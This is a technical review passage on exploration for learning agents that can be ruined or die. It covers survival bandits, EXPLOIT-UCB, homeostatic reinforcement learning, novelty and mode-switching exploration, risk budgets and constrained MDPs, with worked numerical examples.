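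Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can make survival regret sublinear on every problem. A small case shows why. A player with one unit faces two arms, one that wins 60 per cent of the time and one that wins 40 per cent, and can't tell them apart. Someone who always played the better arm would survive one time in three. A player who starts with the worse arm has a 40 per cent chance of reaching 2 units and, even with perfect choices after that, a 5/9 chance of surviving from there, which makes 22 per cent overall. Always starting with the same arm is wrong in one of the two possible arrangements, and tossing a coin is wrong half the time in both. The player can't learn which arm is better before taking this risk, because the first play can already be fatal.

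A more modest standard is *Pareto optimality*: a policy meets it if any other policy that does better on some problem does worse on another. Riou and colleagues apply the standard first to ruin alone. Choose a positive share α_k of the budget for each arm, with the shares adding up to 1. Their lower bound is then the product, over all arms, of

min(1, (P_k(lose)/P_k(win))^(α_k B)).

Any policy with a chance of ruin below this bound on one problem has a chance above it on another. Each factor in the bound is the probability of losing one arm's share of the budget by playing only that arm. The bound is therefore the chance of ruin for an agent that divides its budget among the arms and is ruined only if it loses every share.

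For the three arms in the table, with three units each, the factors are 0.512, 0.125 and 1, so the chance of ruin is their product, 6.4 per cent. An agent that knew which arm was safest would face only a 0.2 per cent chance.

Pareto optimality is still a weak standard. A policy that only ever plays the first arm is Pareto optimal with respect to ruin, because any policy that ever tries another arm does worse when the first arm is good and the other is terrible. The standard excludes policies that can be improved in some cases without doing worse in others, but it doesn't identify a sensible policy. Dividing the budget evenly needs a separate justification, which is that the agent initially has no reason to favour any arm.

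### Giving each arm a share of the budget

EXPLOIT-UCB is an algorithm based on the lower bound. It divides the budget evenly among the arms and keeps a running total of each arm's rewards. In each round, it plays the arm with the highest UCB score among those that haven't lost their share. With a budget of 9 units and three arms, for example, it permanently drops an arm when that arm's total reaches −3.

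Every policy that respects these limits has the same chance of ruin, whatever order it plays the arms in. This is because each arm's future results can be treated as a list written in advance. The agent can read the lists in any order, but it goes broke only if the running total on every list at some point falls by that arm's share. The agent can therefore choose the order that earns the most without raising its chance of ruin.

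The drawback is that an agent can abandon a good arm after a bad start, as a bird might give up on a good feeder after three empty visits. The fast arm has a 51 per cent chance of ever falling three units behind, and an agent that drops it has to keep using the slow arm even after saving thousands of units. By Riou and colleagues' formula for long-run reward, EXPLOIT-UCB earns about 0.071 units per round on these arms. A policy with the same risk of ruin that always ended up on the fast arm would earn 0.094.

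EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE retries dropped arms once the agent's budget has grown enough. It begins as EXPLOIT-UCB with the original budget, B. When the budget first exceeds nB², where n is a number the designer chooses, it restarts with all the arms and treats nB² as its new budget. It restarts again at 2nB², 3nB² and so on, giving each arm a larger share each time. With B = 9 and n = 10, the first restart comes at 810 units and gives each of three arms a share of 270. An arm that gains on average, with odds similar to the fast arm's, will almost never lose that much.

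Riou and colleagues describe the resulting order as exploit, explore, exploit. The agent first stays with whatever seems to be working, a stage that ordinary bandit algorithms don't need. It then explores once ruin has become unlikely, and finally settles on the arm with the highest average reward.

The restarts add hardly any risk. If p is the chance of ruin under EXPLOIT-UCB, the doubling version's chance is at most

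p + p^(nB)/(1 − p^(nB)).

For the three arms in the table, the second term is below one in a billion even when n = 1. A larger n also lengthens the wait. An agent that has dropped the fast arm and earns 0.05 per round needs about 1,440 rounds to reach the 81 units that n = 1 requires, but about 16,000 to reach 810 units.

With n = log T, the doubling version is Pareto-optimal for survival regret as a whole, which answers the question *Open Problem* left unanswered. But this choice of n requires knowing T, the length of the game. Any agent that knows T can explore freely once it has more units than there are rounds left, because it can no longer go broke. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal without knowing T. They also conjecture that the optimality result extends to rewards of any size between −1 and 1.

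### Ruin rates in simulation

The simulations gave each algorithm three arms and 20,000 rounds. Each problem had 200 runs, except the last in the table, which had 500. The calculated column applies the formula for EXPLOIT-UCB to an unlimited game, and the remaining columns give the share of runs that ended in ruin.

| Budget | Average gain of each arm | Calculated | EXPLOIT-UCB | Doubling, n = 10 | UCB | Thompson sampling |
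|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10, 0.05, −0.20 | 6.4% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 10% | 30% |
| 9 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 7.2% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 31% |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.10 | 40.3% | 40% | 52% | 57% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 6.8% | 7% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.10 | 54.9% | 50% | 56% | 68% | 76% |

Thompson sampling, the strongest of these algorithms in ordinary bandits, went broke most often in every problem. Riou and colleagues attribute this to its randomness. With arms whose average gains were 0.08, 0.04 and −0.10, raising the budget from 9 to 30 almost eliminated ruin and gave Thompson sampling the lowest survival regret. But 30 was not a large budget when the best arm gained only 0.01 per round. Whether a budget is large enough to explore freely depends on the odds, which the agent doesn't know at the start.

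An algorithm that avoids ruin more often can still earn less reward. With arms averaging 0.10, 0.05 and 0, EXPLOIT-UCB went broke less than half as often as Thompson sampling but had higher survival regret, because it often dropped the best arm. Survival regret counts ruin only as lost income, so the owner of an expensive robot might reasonably prefer EXPLOIT-UCB even though it earns less.

For arms averaging 0.04, 0.01 and −0.10, the bound above limits the doubling version's ruin rate to 40.3 per cent, but in the table it went broke in 52 per cent of runs with n = 10 and in 54 to 56 per cent with other values of n. Chance would rarely produce such gaps in 200 runs. The simulated program may have differed from the algorithm in the proof, so the doubling version's simulated results are less reliable evidence than the theorem.

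### Simpler rules

Perotto and colleagues tested standard algorithms on a harder problem, with ten arms whose chances of winning ran from 45 to 55 per cent and a budget of 10 units. Over 5,000 rounds, an agent that always played the best arm survived 86 per cent of the time. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 survived 37 per cent of the time, Thompson sampling 36 and UCB 25, no better than always playing the worst of the five winning arms. Perotto and colleagues also split regret into a part from poor choices and a part from ruin, and attributed about four-fifths of the ε-greedy agent's regret to ruin. The theoretical guarantees of UCB and Thompson sampling gave no advantage here because they apply to games that go on long enough for early losses not to matter.

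The obvious fix is to change how the agent chooses arms when its budget falls below a threshold. ONERA's seminar slides *Apprentissage et Planification sous Risque de Ruine* (2022), on learning under risk of ruin, suggest that when the budget is low, the agent should play an arm it knows to be positive, if there is one, and otherwise use any standard algorithm. The arm must be positive because, as in the two-patch example, sticking with a known option makes sense only if that option can keep the agent alive. The designer has to choose the threshold, and the 30-unit simulations show that a safe level for one set of arms can be far too low for another. The agent may also wrongly believe that an arm is positive after a few lucky plays.

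Perotto, Pucel and Farges, in *Time is Budget*, propose a gradual rule for arms that win or lose exactly 1 unit. As the title suggests, the budget takes the role of time in UCB. In the standard formula, the bonus for a neglected arm grows with log n, so it keeps rising even while the agent gets poorer. If the budget simply replaced n, an agent with 500 units would give a neglected arm about twice the bonus as an agent with 5 units, however long each had been playing. Riou and colleagues say the rule has a low risk of ruin in experiments, but they don't say it has a guarantee.

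Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, change the balance between the two parts of the UCB score. If x is an arm's average payout and y its bonus, the new score is

[(1 − α)x^m + αy^m]^(1/m).

With α = 0.5 and m = 1, this ranks the arms exactly as UCB does. Manome and colleagues tuned the two parameters on ordinary two-armed bandits to α = 0.21 and m = 1.30, which gives the bonus much less weight. They then tested survival with 8, 32 or 128 arms, where one arm won 55 per cent of the time and each of the others 45 per cent. Their rule had the highest survival rate and the largest average budget of the five algorithms tested, and Thompson sampling had a poor survival rate with 128 arms.

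This formula doesn't include the budget, so the agent would explore the same way with one unit left as with a thousand. It explores less than UCB would at every level of reserves. The rule's success suggests that UCB explores too much for these problems in general, but it isn't evidence that exploration should vary with reserves. The test also used a fairly generous budget of 10 units per arm, compared with 3 in the 9-unit simulations. Manome and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee and say they can't yet explain why m = 1.30 works well.

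### Known odds and a deadline

Riou and colleagues' theory concerns very long games, so it is of little use for an agent with only a few rounds left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies that case with an agent that is given the odds in advance. The agent works backwards from the last round, as in the calculation for the bird at dusk, but maximizes total reward instead of survival.

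They find that the agent's choice depends on its budget and the time left. With a large enough budget, it plays the arm with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long game ahead, it plays safe because, if ruined, it would lose many future rewards. With a small budget near the end, it gambles, but for a different reason than the bird does. The agent can't lose more than it has, so any part of a loss beyond its remaining budget doesn't count.

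One example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. It can ask the user for more detail, which always gains 1 unit. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The average gains are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best on average. But with one reply left and 10 units of patience, the assistant can lose at most 10, and the averages become 1, 8 and 9. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, the option with the largest nominal loss.

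Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't change this choice, since the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer who can adjust only the rewards for outcomes has to make a harmless alternative more attractive, and that sometimes no such alternative exists. A designer who bears losses beyond the agent's budget therefore can't rely on the risk of ruin to deter the agent. However, the agent knows all the odds, so the model doesn't involve exploration. In a survival bandit with both unknown arms and a close deadline, the agent would have to combine this calculation with the value of learning.

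### Positions, delays and sudden death

In a bandit, every arm is available in every round, so an agent that loses a unit of its budget on an unfamiliar arm can return to a familiar one in the next round. The fruit robot can't do this when it is far from its charger, because it has to keep enough charge for the trip back. A single decision to explore may also commit it to several losses of charge in a row.

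Bandit losses also arrive immediately after each play, so EXPLOIT-UCB can stop playing an arm in time to limit what it risks. If an arm instead gave a reward of 1 on each of fifty plays and then a loss of 100, its running total would rise until the loss arrived, and no division of the budget would have limited the damage. Motor wear and slow poisoning cause delayed harm of this kind.

The most serious omission is actions that can kill the agent regardless of its budget. No play in Riou and colleagues' model loses more than 1 unit, so an agent with a whole number B of units is certain to survive its first B − 1 plays, and a run of small losses is a warning that something is wrong. If the arm that wins 60 per cent of the time also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing the agent on each play, the chance of surviving 20,000 plays would be about two in a billion, whether the agent started with 5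 units or 5 million. The budget-based rules would make matters worse if untried arms carried such a danger, because they let the agents with the largest budgets try the most arms.

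## Setting a state-dependent exploration rate in a learning agent

In a survival bandit, the agent's condition is a single number, the budget. Most agents have several internal variables, such as charge, temperature and wear, and some can be too high as well as too low. To make exploration depend on need, a designer first has to combine these variables into a measure of need.

### Drive as distance from a set point

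Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how animals learn to keep their bodies stable. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set it out in full in 2014. The internal state H is a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal level, its *set point* h\*. The *drive* D measures how far the variables are from their set points:

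D(H) = (Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes the drive rise more and more steeply as a variable moves away from its set point. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the drive it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the fruit robot's set point is a full battery of 60 units, with n = 4 and m = 2, so that its drive is the square of the missing charge. Gaining 5 units is then worth 75 if the robot has 50 units and 375 if it has 20. Another unmet need lowers the value of charging. If the robot with 50 units is also 20 degrees from its ideal temperature, the same 5 units are worth only about 12.

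Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ for the drive at successive steps, the total reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so a higher total means less deviation later. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. A robot that ran its battery down to 1 unit and then recharged would score the same as one that never fell below 50, if both started and finished with the same charge.

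The same algebra implies that dying reduces the agent's total reward surprisingly little. If rewards stop when the agent dies, its total reward is the same as if it had stayed at the fatal deviation forever. Running out of charge therefore counts as no worse than living permanently with almost none, unless the designer adds a separate penalty.

The drive also has no survival threshold. Because it rises ever more steeply as the deficit grows, the agent always prefers the steadier of two options with the same mean. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals avoid risk, but the steadier option would be the wrong choice for a bird that expects to reach dusk with too little food.

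### Why drive does not set the exploration rate

Drive changes the value of outcomes, but an ε-greedy agent explores with the same probability at any level of drive. A softmax agent explores less when its needs are greater, but only as a side effect, as with the hungry bee choosing between two odours. Suppose a robot with τ = 20 can use a charger that gives 5 units or one that gives 4. It picks the weaker charger 37 per cent of the time when it has 50 units and 3 per cent of the time when it has 20. If the designer multiplied the drive by 100, without changing the robot's needs, the robot would almost never pick the weaker charger at either level.

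Keramati and Gutkin consider how an agent could learn without fatal experiments. Their simulated agent starts with no knowledge and can raise or lower one internal variable by one unit at a time. At first, the chance of taking ten steps in a row in the wrong direction is about 1 in 1,000, and each wrong step brings a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. An agent that started 30 units from the set point never went more than 40 units from it. In a large population of such agents, the greatest deviation from the set point over 1,500 trials was 61 units.

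Deviations reportedly stayed bounded across the exploration rates tested, so the theory leaves the rate as a free parameter. But nothing in the simulation was fatal. If death had come at 45 units, the agent that reached 61 would have died. The method also needs small steps and a drive that rises gradually enough to give a warning, and an agent at the edge of a cliff has neither.

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, used agents that died if their energy reached −1 or 1. Energy was each agent's only internal variable. It had a set point of 0 and fell by 0.05 at every step. At each step, the agent could rest or try one of three food sources, only one of which had food at any time. That source gave food on 90 per cent of visits, and each portion added 0.12 to the agent's energy. The food moved to another source with probability 0.01 per step. An agent at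 the set point that found no food would live for 20 steps.

Agents that sensed only their current energy survived only while the food stayed in one place. Yoshida's proposed agent also sensed its previous action and had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It learned to search when the food moved and survived longer. A version that received the reward as an input learned even faster.

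A simple calculation suggests why memory matters here. Assume that the food is equally likely to move to either of the other two sources. After one failed visit, the chance that the food will be at the usual source on the next step is still 90 per cent. After two failures in a row it is 47 per cent, still better than the 26 per cent for each alternative. After three it is 9 per cent, and the agent should go elsewhere. The agent can't work out from its current energy how many visits have just failed or which source it visited, so energy alone isn't enough to decide when to explore.

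Later work does not settle how to set the exploration rate. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, say that having several needs makes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation harder than usual, because an agent that has found water must keep using it while it searches for food. They suggest starting from existing methods that learn a model of the environment, though these methods would probably need changes because the reward depends on the agent's internal state.

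*Interoceptive machine framework* proposes making the softmax temperature a function τ(v) of the agent's internal variables v. In its "conservative" version, τ falls as the agent's condition worsens, and in its "active-search" version τ rises. The paper also subtracts a penalty for poor internal condition from the task reward. A large enough task reward can still outweigh a finite penalty, although the paper suggests that the penalty stops success at the task from making up for internal collapse.

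### Exploring where the agent knows little or has done badly

Other researchers have published rules that do set exploration state by state. Most depend on what the agent has learned, and none of those below depends on its reserves.

Usama and Chang (2019), in *Learning-Driven Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's own Q-values. They turn the values in a state into probabilities p(a) with the softmax formula at τ = 1, then calculate the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

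H(s) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm.

The agent acts at random with probability H(s) instead of ε. With four actions that have equal estimated values, H(s) is 1. It falls to 0.66 when one action's value is 2 higher than the others', and to 0.09 when the lead is 5. The agent therefore explores less as it learns which action is best, without a schedule. Over five runs each, agents using this rule learned a simple ball game and several shooting games faster than agents using ε-greedy or softmax choice.

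The rule needs no tuning, but it depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles the best action's lead over the others. It also treats a state where all actions are known to be equally good the same as one where the agent has learned nothing. The greater problem for an agent that can die is that all actions usually look about the same in a new state. If the fruit robot were ten squares from the shed with 11 units of charge for the first time, H(s) would be close to 1, so the robot would move at random, and three of its four moves would strand it.

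*Exploring More When It Needs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Gao, 2021) describes an algorithm that increases exploration where the agent has done badly. After each test run, the algorithm calculates the return that followed each state and stores the states with the lowest returns in a list of limited length. When the current state resembles one on the list, the agent adds noise of size 0.4 to its action instead of 0.05. The algorithm adjusts how similar the states must be so that the larger noise applies to 40 per cent of steps at first and 20 per cent by the end.

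Guo and Gao tested this on five simulated bodies, adding it to two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and SAC. Most scores rose. With DDPG, the average score rose from 6,550 to 7,541 for a running robot but fell from 1,659 to 1,067 for a one-legged hopper, although Guo and Gao write that their method matched or beat every baseline. Scores varied so much between runs that this drop and several of the gains may be due to chance.

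The rule would be dangerous for an agent with one life, even in familiar surroundings. The fruit robot's worst returns come from being far away with little charge, so it would use eight times the usual noise in those states. Trying something different after a poor result makes sense if a better result was possible, but it is harmful if the result was poor because the state leaves almost no room for error.

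### Switching between exploring and exploiting

An ε-greedy agent decides afresh at each step, so most of its explorations last for a single action. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, compare this with learning to ride a bicycle by turning the handlebars once every few minutes during an ordinary day. Their agents have an exploring mode and an exploiting mode, and can stay in either for many steps. A "blind" trigger switches modes after a set number of steps or at random. An "informed" trigger uses the difference between what the agent expected k steps ago and what has happened since:

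discrepancy = |V(s then) − discounted rewards since then − γᵏV(s now)|

When this difference is large, the agent's estimates are probably poor, so it starts to explore. Because the difference varies in size between games and over training, the threshold adjusts to keep the average rate of switching near a target. Pîslar and colleagues call this adjustment homeostasis, but it regulates the agent's switching, not its reserves. Tokić had already proposed adapting ε to value differences in 2010, though without long periods of exploration.

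In tests of many variants on seven Atari video games, switching modes within a game did better overall than either ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01 or choosing one mode for a whole game. The total amount of exploration didn't predict the score well, so its timing matters too. The evidence for the informed trigger is weaker, since in the main comparison it clearly beat its blind equivalent in only one game, Frostbite.

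In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes and random actions can easily be fatal, random switching did better than switching after a fixed number of steps. Pîslar and colleagues suggest this is because random switching produces some lucky games with very little exploration. An agent that plays many games can benefit from a few lucky ones, but an agent with one life would have to be lucky the first time.

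*Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, counted how many of an agent's last ten actions before the end of a game were exploratory, using ten Atari games. With ordinary exploration, the share was about 10 per cent, the same as over the whole game. With mode switching, it was higher and rose as the agents improved. The post suggests that in tasks with safety constraints, designers could keep periods of exploration away from states that end the episode.

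Grouping exploratory actions doesn't make each one safer. On a narrow path 100 steps long, where half of all random actions are fatal, an agent with ε = 0.1 would die after 20 steps on average, and 0.6 per cent of agents would reach the end. If the agent instead took ten random actions in a row, starting at a random point, it would cover 45 steps on average before exploring, but only 0.1 per cent of agents would survive. In a similar simulation in the ICLR post, switching agents also got further down a path with fatal squares on both sides.

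*VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) combines the value discrepancy with a measure of novelty, 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state or very similar-looking ones. The algorithm compares each signal with its recent average, converts it into a probability of exploring, and averages the two probabilities. The agent then takes a random action with the averaged probability. A target keeps the overall exploration rate near 0.01 after early training. In Frostbite and Gravitar, two of the four games studied most closely, the algorithm beat ε-greedy exploration, softmax choice and a method that adds noise to the network, although each result comes from only three runs.

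Captari and colleagues examined 20 Frostbite games and found that the novelty signal rose towards the end of each game and that the agent explored more as it came close to losing. They interpret this as a useful search for better policies, which it may be when another game follows. But states close to failure tend to remain unfamiliar, because agents that enter them either die or learn to stay away, so a novelty rule keeps prompting exploration there.

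Moving exploration to those states can make a fatal failure much more likely, even if the total amount of exploration stays the same. Suppose a random action has a 0.0001 chance of being fatal on 900 of 1,000 steps and a 0.25 chance on the other 100. An agent with ε = 0.01 throughout would average ten random actions over the full 1,000 steps, one of them on the dangerous steps, and has a 78 per cent chance of surviving. If an average of five of the ten fall on the dangerous steps instead, its chance of surviving drops to 28 per cent.

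Novelty and entropy rules both make an agent explore in dangerous states because it knows little about them. The value-discrepancy rule makes it explore there when something unexpected happens, such as a battery draining faster than predicted. Guo and Gao's rule would make it explore there even if it knew the danger well.

### When the best noise is the same everywhere

For one class of problems, it is possible to calculate the best amount of exploration exactly, and it doesn't depend on the state at all. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that controls a quantity x, such as the position of a trolley, by choosing a push u. Over a short time dt, x changes by

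(Ax + Bu)dt + (Cx + Du)dW,

where dW is a random disturbance and A, B, C and D are constants. The problem is *linear-quadratic*, meaning that x and u affect the motion linearly and the reward depends on them through squares and products. The agent also receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action distribution, which stands for the benefit of exploring.

The best policy draws u from a normal distribution. Its mean depends on x, but its variance is

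σ² = λ/(N − k₂D²),

where N is the weight of u² in the cost and k₂ is a negative constant that describes how sharply the value function curves. Since x doesn't appear, the agent should use the same noise at every position.

The reason is that noise of a given variance σ² causes the same average loss, ½(N − k₂D²)σ², and earns the same entropy bonus, ½λ ln σ² plus a constant, in every state. Setting σ² = λ/(N − k₂D²) maximizes the bonus minus the loss. The loss doesn't depend on x because a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, and the bonus doesn't depend on x because the designer chose a single λ for all states.

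These assumptions exclude fatal states. The position can be any number, the agent can apply any force, and the process never stops. At x = 1,000 the trolley incurs a large penalty, but it can still come back. A cliff at x = 10 would make the value function drop suddenly there, so it could no longer be quadratic.

Wang and colleagues also derive a more general formula for the variance, λ/(N − D²v″(x)), where v″(x) is the curvature of the value function at x. With λ = 0.1 and N = D = 1, the variance is 0.05 where the curvature is −1 and 0.01 where it is −9. If the value function bends down more sharply near a precipice, the formula therefore gives less noise there. When D is zero, though, the variance stays the same right up to the edge, because in continuous time the noise in the pushes averages out at once. A real robot's pushes last long enough for a single bad one to send it over the edge.

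### A risk budget

A rule for an agent that can die should refer directly to the danger. The rule below is an illustration, not a tested algorithm. Let h(s) be the probability that an exploratory action in state s leads to irreversible failure. If the agent explores with probability ε(s), exploration adds a risk of ε(s)h(s) on that step. The designer chooses a total acceptable risk and divides it into allowances b, one for each step. The agent then keeps to

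ε(s) ≤ b/h(s), and never more than 1.

Exploration adds at most b to the risk at each step. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the risk from exploration over the agent's life is at most the sum of these allowances, even if the dangers at different steps are related.

If the designer accepts a 1 per cent risk over 1,000 steps and divides it equally among them, b is 0.00001. The agent can then explore with probability 0.1 in states where h is 0.0001, but where h is 0.25 it can explore with probability only 0.00004, or once in 25,000 steps on average.

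Dividing the risk budget equally is simple but wasteful. If half of the 1,000 steps are of each kind, the agent takes about 50 exploratory actions in the safer states and 0.02 in the dangerous ones, yet each group uses half of the risk. Giving the whole budget to the safer states would double their exploratory actions to 100. Exploring in the dangerous states is worth its share of the risk only if the agent learns at least 2,500 times as much from one action there as from one in the safer states.

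The budget also limits how much the agent can explore. However long the agent lives, an accepted risk of 1 per cent allows an average of 100 exploratory actions if h is always 0.0001, and 0.04 if h is always 0.25. To explore more, the agent has to find safer states or safer ways to explore.

### How reserves change the danger

The agent's reserves affect the rule through h. In Yoshida's task, suppose the food stays in one place and the agent knows where it is, so an exploratory visit to another source always fails. The agent then returns to the usual source, which fails one time in ten, and dies if too many visits fail before it has rebuilt its energy. With b = 0.00001, the limits are approximately as follows.

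| Energy before exploring | h | Highest ε |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| −0.90 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| −0.85 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| −0.80 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| −0.75 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Each additional 0.05 of energy lets the agent survive one more failure, which divides h by about ten. At −0.70 there is hardly any limit on exploration, although the agent is still far below its set point. Drive would be a poor guide here because, with Yoshida's formula, D = x², it falls only from 0.90 to 0.49 while the acceptable exploration rate rises from almost zero to almost 1.

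In the actual task the food can move, which would raise the smallest values of h. Dangers that reserves don't protect against would also raise them. If each visit to an unfamiliar source carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of sudden death, even an agent at its set point could explore at most 1 per cent of the time.

### When staying put is fatal

The rule so far assumes that the familiar action is safe. If that action is fatal with probability g(s), the hazard is (1 − ε)g + εh, as it was for the walking robot. Exploration adds only ε(h − g) to the hazard, so the limit becomes ε ≤ b/(h − g) when h is larger than g. When h is smaller, exploring reduces the risk and need not be limited.

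Suppose an agent in Yoshida's task has energy for one more step and has just had three failed visits in a row. Its usual source now has an 8 per cent chance of feeding it, and each other source has a 41 per cent chance. Counting only the next step, g is 0.92 and h is 0.59. The original rule would limit ε to about 0.00002 and keep the agent at a source where it will almost certainly starve, whereas the corrected rule makes it leave.

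Both probabilities have to include deaths that come later. At the exhausted patch in the earlier example, an agent with 10 units can't die on the next step whatever it does, so if the probabilities covered only that step, waiting until the last unit would appear safe.

### When the estimate of danger is wrong

The guarantee depends on the agent having the right value for h. If it uses an estimate ĥ, the risk it actually takes on each step is b × h/ĥ. If it estimates h as 0.0001 when h is really 0.01, it explores 10 per cent of the time, and its chance of dying within 1,000 steps is 63 per cent instead of the accepted 1 per cent. An error this large on only 20 of the steps uses twice the whole budget. Overestimating h only makes the agent explore less than it could.

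An estimate that is right on average can also be unsafe. Suppose h is 0.01 in every state, and the agent's estimates are 0.0001 in half of them and 0.0199 in the rest, which average to the correct value. The agent explores 10 per cent of the time in the first half and 0.05 per cent in the second, so its average risk per step is 50 times the allowance. Over 1,000 steps split evenly between the two halves, it has a 39 per cent chance of dying. The rule allows the most exploration where the estimate is lowest, so the agent explores most in the states whose danger it has underestimated.

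The agent should therefore use an upper bound on h instead of its best guess. In a state it knows nothing about, the only certain upper bound is 1, which limits ε to 0.00001. Usama and Chang's rule would set ε close to 1 in the same state. To explore there more often, the agent needs to get evidence about the danger without trying the action.

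## Restricting exploration to actions that can be shown safe

An agent can have good evidence that an action is safe without having tried it. The designer may know how much charge each move uses, that the ground changes only gradually from one square to the next, or that a certain cautious policy has worked for years. Methods for safe exploration all need some knowledge of this kind to limit which actions the agent may try. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody could certify even one policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment behaves.

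### A limit on expected cost

A designer who knows very little about the environment may still be able to recognize harm when it happens. That is enough to set up a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which the agent receives a cost c at every step as well as a reward r. The designer puts a limit d on the total cost the agent may expect:

maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

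Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from earning a high score through harmful behavior.

However, the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the cost is 1 if the agent dies during an episode and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of dying in an episode, so a limit of 0.01 permits an average of one death per hundred episodes. A robot that runs one episode a day at this limit has a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving a year. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a limit of about 0.00003.

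Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.9, a death at step 44 adds only 0.0097 to the cost, so a policy that killed the agent at step 44 of every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.01. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that an expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep its distance at every step because a collision can happen in any one of them.

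One response is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but in 15 per cent of episodes a guard raises the cost to 20, so its average cost is 4.7. The long route always costs 4. A limit of 5 on the average cost of all episodes allows both routes, and the short one earns more. The same limit on the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes allows only the long route.

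When death is the only cost, limiting CVaR is equivalent to setting a stricter limit on the chance of death. If death has a cost of 1 and one episode in a hundred is fatal, the worst 5 per cent of episodes include all the fatal ones and have an average cost of 0.2. Limiting this average, the CVaR, to 0.01 is the same as limiting the chance of death to 0.0005.

### Limits that hold only after training

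Many CMDP algorithms turn the limit into an adjustable penalty. They maximize

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

and they raise the multiplier λ while the expected cost is above d and lower it, though never below zero, while the cost is below d.

Suppose a short cut through a ditch earns the fruit robot 5 extra points per episode on average and destroys it 5 per cent of the time. The robot will avoid the short cut once λ × 0.05 exceeds 5, which happens when λ passes 100. If λ starts at zero and rises each episode by the excess of the death rate over the allowed one in a hundred, 0.05 − 0.01, it takes 2,500 episodes to reach 100, and about 125 robots are destroyed in that time. After that, λ hovers around 100 and the robot takes the short cut in about one episode in five, which keeps the death rate at the allowed level. Raising λ faster would save many of the 125 robots. Even if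 a designer started λ at 100, the robot would still have to learn that the short cut is what destroys it.

Among the alternatives Lin and colleagues describe, trust-region methods limit how far each update can change the policy. Another method improves the reward while the cost is within its limit and reduces the cost when it isn't. Vignola and colleagues write that CMDP algorithms generally ensure safety only once they have converged, and may break the limit while they learn. These algorithms therefore generally can't guarantee that an agent will survive its exploration.

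### Exploring only where there is a way back

For environments that aren't ergodic, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that an agent follow a plan only if its chance of being able to return afterwards is above a threshold that the designer sets. The agent estimates this chance before exploring, using its beliefs about where its actions lead. A robot at the top of a sandy slope might believe that, if it went down, it could climb back up with probability 0.95. Under a threshold of 0.99, it would have to stay at the top, however much it could learn at the bottom.

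This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. The safety threshold for each trip also has to be stricter than it might seem, because the risk accumulates. An agent that makes 100 independent trips, each with a 99 per cent chance of return, has only a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them.

A strict version of the rule would prevent a battery-powered agent from moving at all. If the state includes charge, every move is irreversible, because the agent can go back to the same square but not with the same charge. The fruit robot can avoid this problem because reaching the shed restores both its position and its charge. The rule therefore only requires the robot to keep enough charge to return to the shed.

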